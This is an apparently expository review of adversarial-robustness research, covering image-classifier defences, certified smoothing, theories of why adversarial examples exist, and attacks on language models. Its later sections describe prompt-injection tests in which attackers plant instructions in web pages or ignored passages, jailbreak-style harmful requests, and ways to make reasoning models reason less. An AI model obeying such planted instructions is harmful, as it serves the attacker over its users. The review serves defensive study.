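Most of the improvement on CIFAR-10 came from more training data. In *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training*, Huang, Chen and Lin (2026) compare training methods with and without synthetic pictures. Standard adversarial training on the real pictures alone gives 84.6% clean and 55.3% robust accuracy. Adding a million pictures from an image-generating diffusion model gives 91.1% and 63.4%, with a slightly smaller network. With 20 million, the figures are 92.4% and 67.3%.

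The runs with more pictures also lasted longer, so the extra data does not account for all of those 12 points. But when training on the original pictures goes on longer, robust accuracy on test pictures tends to start falling while the training loss is still improving. One of the strong networks that Amini and colleagues tested had 93% robust accuracy on its training pictures and 74% on test pictures. Extra data helps so much because such a network easily becomes robust on pictures it has seen but has difficulty with new ones.

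Larger networks have helped less. Moving to a network of 267 million parameters and increasing the synthetic pictures from 20 million to 50 million together added 3.4 points. Bartoldson and colleagues then beat that result by almost a point, with the same amount of computing, by training a network of 79 million parameters on more pictures.

New algorithms improve robustness least when data is plentiful. Huang's team trained the classifier to make its internal representation of a picture resemble a diffusion model's. This added 2.4 points of robust accuracy without synthetic data but only about 0.6 with 20 million synthetic pictures. Their best model has 95.1% clean and 72.0% robust accuracy. It is less robust than the record holder but makes about a quarter fewer mistakes on unaltered pictures.

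### A plateau near 90%

If a shortage of data were the whole problem, enough synthetic pictures would solve it. Bartoldson's team tested this by fitting a scaling law, a formula that predicts loss from the size of the network and the amount of data. With perfect synthetic pictures it has the form

loss(N, D) = A/Nᵃ + B/Dᵇ + E,

where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training pictures, and the other constants come from the fit. The first two terms shrink towards zero as N and D grow. E is the loss that no amount of scaling removes. Further terms account for imperfect synthetic pictures, which raise this floor.

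The team trained networks of eight sizes, from 6 to 316 million parameters, on up to 100 million pictures. The formula they fitted to the results, converted to accuracy, levels off near 90%. Reaching that level would take roughly 10³⁰ operations, which they put at 3,000 years on 25,000 of the best AI chips of the time. That is several hundred million times the computing used for their own record, so the 90% figure extrapolates very far beyond their results. It also applies to only one family of networks and one training recipe.

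Their best model got 2,629 of the 10,000 test pictures wrong under AutoAttack. Three members of the team and GPT-4 tried to classify the altered versions of these pictures. The three people averaged about 64% correct. If they had also correctly classified the 7,371 pictures the model got right, their overall accuracy would be 90.46%, very close to the fitted limit.

The team judged 727 of the 2,629 pictures invalid because they no longer recognisably showed their original class. A picture counted as valid if at least two of the four raters named the original class, or if one did so with high confidence. For 39% of the invalid pictures, most raters made the same wrong choice as the network, because the attack had produced a fairly clear image of something else. The others had become too ambiguous to classify.

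A target of 100% therefore makes little sense at this limit. If an allowed change makes a picture of one animal look to people like another, the test marks a classifier correct only if it gives an answer that people would call wrong. Bartoldson's team propose removing such pictures from the test, which raises their model's score from 73.7% to 79.5%.

Invalid pictures account for only about 7 of the 26 points the model lost, and the rest came from pictures that still passed as valid. The 90.46% figure doesn't measure human robustness, because the attack targeted the network and not the people. There were three raters, all from the team, so the close match with the scaling law may be partly luck.

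Later results have not settled whether the limit is right. MeanSparse added 1.6 points with no further training. In Huang's comparison, a vision transformer, a newer network design, reached 71.3% with 50 million synthetic pictures, against 70.7% for the older design. A curve fitted to the older design may not hold for the newer one, but both results are still far below 90%. In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) found that even the most robust networks confidently put vast numbers of images in classes where people would not, which invalid test pictures cannot explain.

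### Randomised smoothing

The robust accuracies above are only upper bounds. A certified defence gives a lower bound instead. Randomised smoothing, which Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter analysed in 2019, does this for networks of any size because it treats the network as a black box:

1. Make many copies of the picture x and add fresh Gaussian noise to each, with standard deviation σ in every pixel value.
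2. Classify every copy, and answer with the most common class.
3. From the counts, compute a lower bound p on the probability that a noisy copy gets that class.
4. If p is above one half, no perturbation with an L2 length below R = σ·Φ⁻¹(p) can change the majority answer.

Here Φ⁻¹(p) is the point on a standard bell curve with a share p of the area under the curve to its left. For p = 0.9 it is about 1.28, so with noise of 0.5 the safe radius is 0.5 × 1.28, or about 0.64.

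The formula follows from how slowly the cloud of noisy copies moves. When an attacker adds r to the picture, the whole cloud shifts by r, but the set of images to which the network gives the top class stays where it is. The worst case is a set with a flat boundary at right angles to r, so that the shift carries the cloud straight towards the edge. If the set contains a share p of the original cloud, its edge is σ·Φ⁻¹(p) away from x. After the shift, the edge is closer by ‖r‖, and the set contains a share

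Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖r‖/σ)

of the cloud. This stays above one half as long as ‖r‖ is less than σ·Φ⁻¹(p). In the example, a perturbation of length 0.3 could reduce the top class's share from 90% to 75% at worst, and one of length 0.64 could reduce it to 50%.

Certified accuracy is the share of test pictures that a classifier labels correctly with a safe radius of at least a given size. On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues reached 49% for a radius of 0.5. *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues, 2023) raised this to 71% by using a ready-made diffusion model to remove the noise before classification.

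A radius of 0.5 is small for an ImageNet picture. A change of that size, spread evenly over the picture's 150,528 pixel values, shifts each one by about a third of one brightness level out of 255. More noise would allow a larger radius, but it would also hide more of the picture, so the network would make more mistakes.

Sampling also limits the radius. If all 1,000 copies get the same class, the defender can only say with 99.9% confidence that p is at least 0.993. With noise of 0.5, the radius is then at most 1.23. Using 100,000 copies raises the maximum to 1.9 but takes a hundred times as much computation for each picture.

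The guarantee also directly covers only perturbations measured in the L2 norm. On CIFAR-10, a perturbation that changes all 3,072 pixel values by the same amount has an L2 length about 55 times that amount. The radius of 0.64 therefore guarantees safety only up to about 3/255 per pixel value. Covering the usual 8/255 would take a radius of 1.74, close to the maximum for 100,000 copies. Huang and colleagues note that certified defences often either slow classification considerably or do worse than adversarially trained networks when tested with attacks.

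### Other perturbations and other uses

Robustness to one kind of perturbation carries over only partly to others. Huang's best CIFAR-10 model, trained against L-infinity attacks, keeps 73.7% accuracy against L2 perturbations of length 0.5, while the best model in RobustBench's L2 ranking keeps 87.3%. Between two of the DM-AT networks in Huang's comparison, L-infinity accuracy rises from 67.3% to 70.7% but L2 accuracy falls slightly, from 70.3% to 69.8%. *Auto-ART* (2026), which describes an automated testing tool, reports an average worst-case gap of 23.5 points across norms for ten models.

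Results on ImageNet are more encouraging. Singh, Croce and Hein (2023) found in *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet* that small changes to a network's design and training improved its resistance to unfamiliar attacks even more than its resistance to the L-infinity attacks used in training. The large network of Wang and colleagues scores 71.0% under L-infinity attacks and 70.4% under L2 attacks, but only 46.7% under L1 attacks, which limit the sum of the pixel changes.

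Adversarial training has also helped researchers understand networks. In an ordinary network, the gradient with respect to the pixels looks mostly like noise. Tsipras and colleagues found that in adversarially trained networks it tends to follow edges and other features that people notice. The misleading pictures in Bartoldson's study fit this finding, because an attack that follows a robust network's gradient can produce an image that people recognise as the wrong class.

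Huang's team examined the networks' inner layers with sparse autoencoders, which reconstruct a layer's output from a few features chosen from a long list. On ImageNet, using diffusion models in adversarial training improved robustness and reduced the reconstruction error. The lower error means the layers were easier to break down into separate features, but it does not show that those features mean anything to a person.

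## Why does the weakness persist, and does it affect today's models?

Researchers still disagree about why adversarial examples exist, although most of the proposed explanations are compatible. Models that handle text, or both text and images, have the same weakness, but it is harder to measure in them.

### Many small changes add up

Szegedy's team had guessed in 2013 that the errors lie in rare "pockets" among the possible inputs. A year later, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, proposed a simpler cause: networks are too close to linear. A linear classifier multiplies each input value by a weight and adds up the results. Suppose an attacker changes every value by ε, upwards where the weight is positive and downwards where it is negative. The score then rises by

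ε × m × n,

where m is the average size of a weight and n is the number of input values. An ImageNet picture has 150,528 values. If the average weight size is 0.01 and each value changes by 1/255, the smallest step in an ordinary image file, the score shifts by 150,528 × 0.01 ÷ 255, or about 5.9. In a two-class classifier, that is enough to turn 95% confidence in the right answer into 95% confidence in the wrong one. If the signs of the changes are random, they mostly cancel, and the typical shift is only about 0.015. This is why random noise of the same size does so little damage.

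Goodfellow's team tested the idea with the fast gradient sign method, a one-step attack that should work well only if the network is nearly linear. With each pixel changed by at most 0.25, the attack raised a linear classifier's error rate on 3s and 7s from 1.6% to 99% and made a neural network misclassify 89.4% of MNIST digits.

But as Salvatore and colleagues point out, near-linearity doesn't explain why attacks that take many small steps are so much stronger than attacks that take one. The sum also leaves out the evidence for the right class, which adds up over the same 150,528 values. Having many inputs makes a classifier fragile only if it gives a lot of weight to patterns that barely show in real pictures, and linearity doesn't explain why training would produce such weights.

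### Useful patterns that people cannot see

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that these faint patterns help the network classify. They define a feature as any function f that turns a picture x into a number. With two classes labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if the average of y·f(x) is positive. It is robustly useful if the average stays positive when an attacker chooses the worst allowed perturbation for each picture. Ordinary training rewards every useful feature, robust or not, and an attacker can then reverse the non-robust ones, as in the example Tsipras's team constructed.

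To test this, the team altered each CIFAR-10 training picture slightly, until an ordinary network assigned it to a wrong class, and then labelled it with that class. A picture of a dog might get a faint perturbation towards "cat" and the label "cat". To a person, the pictures looked mislabelled. The team trained a new network on these pictures alone and tested it on ordinary ones with correct labels. It got 63.3% right when they chose the wrong classes at random, and 43.7% when they gave all pictures from the same original class the same wrong label. Guessing would give 10%, and ordinary training gave 95.3%. The perturbations towards "cat" must therefore have contained something that real pictures of cats also contain.

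Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, objected that the perturbations might also carry weak traces of robust features. He attributed at least 23.5 points of an 88% accuracy in the random-label version to such traces. The lower figure, 43.7%, is better evidence because these traces are less likely to explain it. In the version that produced it, the visible dog always points to the wrong answer, so a network that relied on robust features would do badly on the test.

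A second experiment by Ilyas's team has held up less well. The team reported that ordinary training on pictures with the non-robust features removed gave good robustness. When Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) repeated this in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, the network had only 2.0% robust accuracy at 8/255, compared with 61.6% for adversarial training. They found that the "robust" pictures still contained non-robust features.

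Other adversarial examples contain no useful pattern. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, designed an attack that fools one network while keeping ten similar networks correct. It succeeded on 98.6% of pictures, but only 0.8% of the resulting pictures transferred to a newly trained network, compared with 52.1% for ordinary PGD. When he repeated the relabelling test with these pictures, the network trained on them got just 2.5% of ordinary test pictures right.

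He also built a dataset with no fragile patterns. Each picture is all black or all white, with slight pixel noise, and 10% of the labels are wrong. A linear rule can resist changes of up to 0.9 per pixel. But a deep network trained until it fits even the wrong labels has to bend its boundary around them, and a change of 0.01 then flips its answer on almost every test picture.

Ilyas's team replied that they had never claimed all adversarial examples come from features. Crawford's team tried to measure how many do. They trained four more copies of a network from different random starting points and checked whether each perturbation also changed the copies' answers. If it did not, they counted it as a bug in the original network. A sizeable share of successful small perturbations were bugs, while most larger ones used features. Bugs were also easy to undo. After a random crop, flip or slight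 rotation, the attacked network returned to the right label for 86% of examples made with Nakkiran's method, but for under 5% of ordinary PGD examples.

### Crowded layers

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, propose that the cause is superposition, in which a layer represents more features than it has dimensions. Each feature corresponds to a direction in the layer. There are more directions than dimensions, so they cannot all be at right angles, and activating one feature slightly activates others. This does little harm on ordinary inputs, where few features are active at once, but an attacker can activate many together. If 99 features each overlap a target feature by 0.2, raising each of them by 0.02 raises the target by about 0.4.

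Gorton and Lewis directly controlled superposition in small artificial models that pack 100 features into 20 dimensions. More superposition generally made the models easier to attack, and adversarial training reduced superposition. However, vulnerability dropped for a while when the features formed opposite pairs.

For ResNet18, a real image classifier, they could test only whether robustness affects superposition, because nobody knows how to adjust superposition in such a network. They used sparse autoencoders and took a lower reconstruction error as a sign of less superposition. More robust versions had lower errors. PGD also increased the number of active features in the last block of layers from 126 to 351. Both results fit the theory, but reconstruction error is an indirect measure, because a network whose activity varied in fewer directions would also be easier to reconstruct, even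 if its features overlapped just as much.

### Regions that fill the space

Salvatore's team measured the set of all images that a network assigns to a class with over 90% confidence. To collect samples, they repeatedly started from random noise and followed the gradient until the network was confident enough. They then computed the participation ratio,

(λ₁ + … + λ_D)² / (λ₁² + … + λ_D²),

where the λs are the variances of the samples along each of their D principal directions. If the samples vary equally in k directions and not at all in the rest, the ratio is k.

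The ratio was about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072 for an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, but only about 10 for real pictures of a class. The team conclude that the network's version of "cat" fills almost the whole space, so every picture of something else is close to it. Across 18 networks, higher robust accuracy went with a lower ratio, but the most robust networks still had a ratio of about 250. CLIP, an OpenAI model that matches pictures to captions, gave regions just as large for a string of random letters as for "a photo of a bedroom".

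The correlation between high dimension and easy attacks is weaker evidence than it looks, because of how the team collected the samples. A fragile network becomes confident after a tiny change to the starting noise, so its samples remain almost pure noise, which varies in nearly every direction. The dimension measured from those samples therefore partly reflects how easy the network is to attack. The team also hasn't shown that shrinking the class regions makes a network robust. In their simplified model, the squared distance from a random image to a class region falls from about 500 to about 50 as the region grows to full dimension. A squared distance of 50 is a distance of about 7, while the usual limit of 8/255 per pixel value allows a distance of at most 1.74.

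### Which explanations are compatible?

Most of these explanations are compatible. Gorton and Lewis's sum of small overlaps has the same form as Goodfellow's sum, with hidden features in place of pixels. They also explain the relabelling test by arguing that a perturbation activates many individually useful features, so a new network can learn from it. A network that responds to thousands of faint patterns would also accept images that vary in thousands of directions, as Salvatore's team found.

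The explanations differ more on what a network would lose if the weakness were fixed. If the fragile features are useful, a network that ignores them may lose accuracy. If superposition is the main cause, robustness uses up capacity. If the cause is bugs specific to one network, removing them should be less of a sacrifice, but it would leave the attacks that transfer between networks, which are the ones an outsider can use.

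### Models that reason before answering

In January 2025, Wojciech Zaremba, a co-author of the 2013 paper, returned to the problem with Nitishinskaya and other colleagues at OpenAI. Their paper, *Trading inference-time compute for adversarial robustness*, tested o1-preview and o1-mini, language models that reason in intermediate steps before they answer. The team varied how much computation the models spent on reasoning and did not train them against the attacks.

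Many of the tasks had clear right answers. In one group, the model solved a mathematics problem while an attacker controlled a passage that the model was told to ignore. The attacker might try to make it answer 42, or the correct answer plus one. In another task, the model answered a question using a web page in which the attacker had planted instructions. The team also tested altered photographs, requests for harmful information and compliance with one of OpenAI's rules.

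On most of the clear-cut tasks, longer reasoning reduced the attacks' success rate, often to nearly zero. Forty human testers attacking o1-preview needed an average of 11.0 attempts for a successful attack at the lowest reasoning level and 22.6 at the highest, though the three levels in between were all close to 16.

There were several exceptions. When the attacker's goal was to make the model give the correct answer plus one, a small increase in reasoning sometimes helped the attack, because the model first had to be able to find the correct answer. OpenAI's *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (2025), a web summary of the study, also reports that attackers could sometimes make a model reason less or use its reasoning unproductively. On requests for harmful information, an automated attacker kept succeeding within a few attempts at every reasoning level. The team attributes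 this partly to grading, since some of the information is harmless in other contexts and the model's answer may not have broken any rule.

Reasoning also helped little with photographs that attackers had altered to fool other models. These photographs fooled a version of o1 with vision 46% of the time, and still fooled it 39% of the time at the highest reasoning level shown. Accuracy on the unaltered photographs rose too, so some of the improvement may just be better classification overall.

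McDonald, Lei and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Get RICH or Die Scaling*, presented at ICLR 2026, that a model can't reason its way to the right answer if the attack has already corrupted its internal representation of the picture. They therefore expected reasoning to help more after adversarial training. The table shows their results for three related models on the same 200 photographs, each with 30 possible answers.

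| Model | Adversarial training | Accuracy on unaltered photographs, without and with reasoning | Accuracy on altered photographs, without and with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-v1.5 | None | 69.5%, 82.0% | 38.0%, 44.5% |
| FARE-LLaVA-v1.5 | Light, on the image encoder only | 61.5%, 71.0% | 56.0%, 65.5% |
| Delta2-LLaVA-v1.5 | Extensive | 62.0%, 72.5% | 62.0%, 73.0% |

On altered photographs, reasoning added 6.5 points for the ordinary model and 11 for the most robust one. With 200 photographs, that difference amounts to nine pictures, which alone is weak evidence that reasoning helps robust models more. Other tests support the same conclusion. Reasoning added only half a point for Llama-3.2-Vision-90B, a much larger model without this training. A 20-billion-parameter reasoning model gained significantly from longer reasoning only after the team had made its image encoder robust.

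They also ran white-box attacks with a very large limit of 64/255. Repeating a protective instruction five times in the prompt raised the average number of steps an attacker needed from 25 to 63 for the most robust model, but only from 6 to 7 for the ordinary one. This is evidence that the repetition delays attacks, not that it stops them, and the attacks ran for at most 100 steps. The robust models also do worse on unaltered photographs, a familiar drawback of robustness.

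Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025) found in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* that longer reasoning consistently reduced robustness when the intermediate steps were accessible.

### Larger models

Making a model larger does not reliably protect it. In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024, presented at ICML 2025), Howe, McKenzie and colleagues attacked language models with 7.6 million to 14 billion parameters, mostly on classification tasks such as spam detection. An attack on film-review classifiers succeeded almost every time against the smallest model and less than 20% of the time against one with 12 billion parameters. But on spam detection, the attack succeeded more often against a model with 6.7 billion parameters than against one with 124 million.

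The team also compared the computation needed for attack and defence. When a defender doubled the computation used for adversarial training, an attacker could keep the same success rate without doubling theirs. This held at every model size tested, though the attacker's advantage shrank as models grew. If the trend continues, defence could eventually need less computation than attack for large models. This prediction extrapolates from models that are small by current standards, and the o1 models in OpenAI's study are also old now.

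### What counts as a successful attack on text?

With images, the threat model sets a numerical limit on changes, and a program can check the label. No similar rule defines which changes to a request keep its meaning. Zaremba's team note that adversarial training needs a known set of allowed changes, and developers can't list every way to reword a harmful request in advance.

Judging whether an attack has worked is also difficult. A program can't reliably tell whether a model has refused, so Howe's team used another language model as the judge. In OpenAI's study, human raters always agreed with the automatic grader on whether an attack had made the model output a particular word. They often disagreed about whether a reply was harmful, because there is no clear line between general information and usable instructions.

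Carlini described a further problem in *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, his talk to AI alignment researchers. Text consists of separate words or word fragments, so an attacker can't change it smoothly, as they can with pixel values. Whether the model gave dangerous instructions is also a yes-or-no question, which provides no gradient to guide the attack. Researchers can use a smoother substitute, such as the probability that the reply begins by agreeing to help, but if an attack on the substitute fails, other attacks might still succeed.

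An audience member asked whether text might be easier to defend than images, since an attacker has far fewer choices with text. Carlini thought it might be, but said nobody could tell. He said he could test an image defence in two days, but doubted that anyone knew how to do the same for a language model.

### Nine thousand papers

In the same talk, Carlini said researchers had written over 9,000 papers in ten years and made "very limited progress". OpenAI's summary and the paper by Zaremba's team both quote him as saying the field "got nowhere". Those words are not in the transcript, though he warned his audience that they could end up with "nothing to show for it".

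The milder version is easier to defend. Carlini based it partly on the plateau in CIFAR-10 results after 2020, and on the many published defences he had broken, including the one from IEEE S&P 2024. But adversarial training has raised robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 considerably since 2018, so the field has made some progress.

Carlini also suggested that the field may have made its problem too hard by assuming that the attacker has full access to the model and controls every pixel. He said that making a model classify a cat as guacamole "is not a real threat". Few real attackers need their changes to be invisible. The malicious PDF files in Biggio's 2013 study, for example, only had to keep working.

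He argues for keeping the strict, worst-case test because it also covers accidents. If someone trying to cause a failure can't do it, chance won't either. This is sound for the changes that the test allows, but a model that resists small pixel changes may still fail in fog or with a new camera. Conversely, a model that fails the test may still be reliable when nobody is attacking it, because random noise rarely causes the errors that an attacker can find easily.
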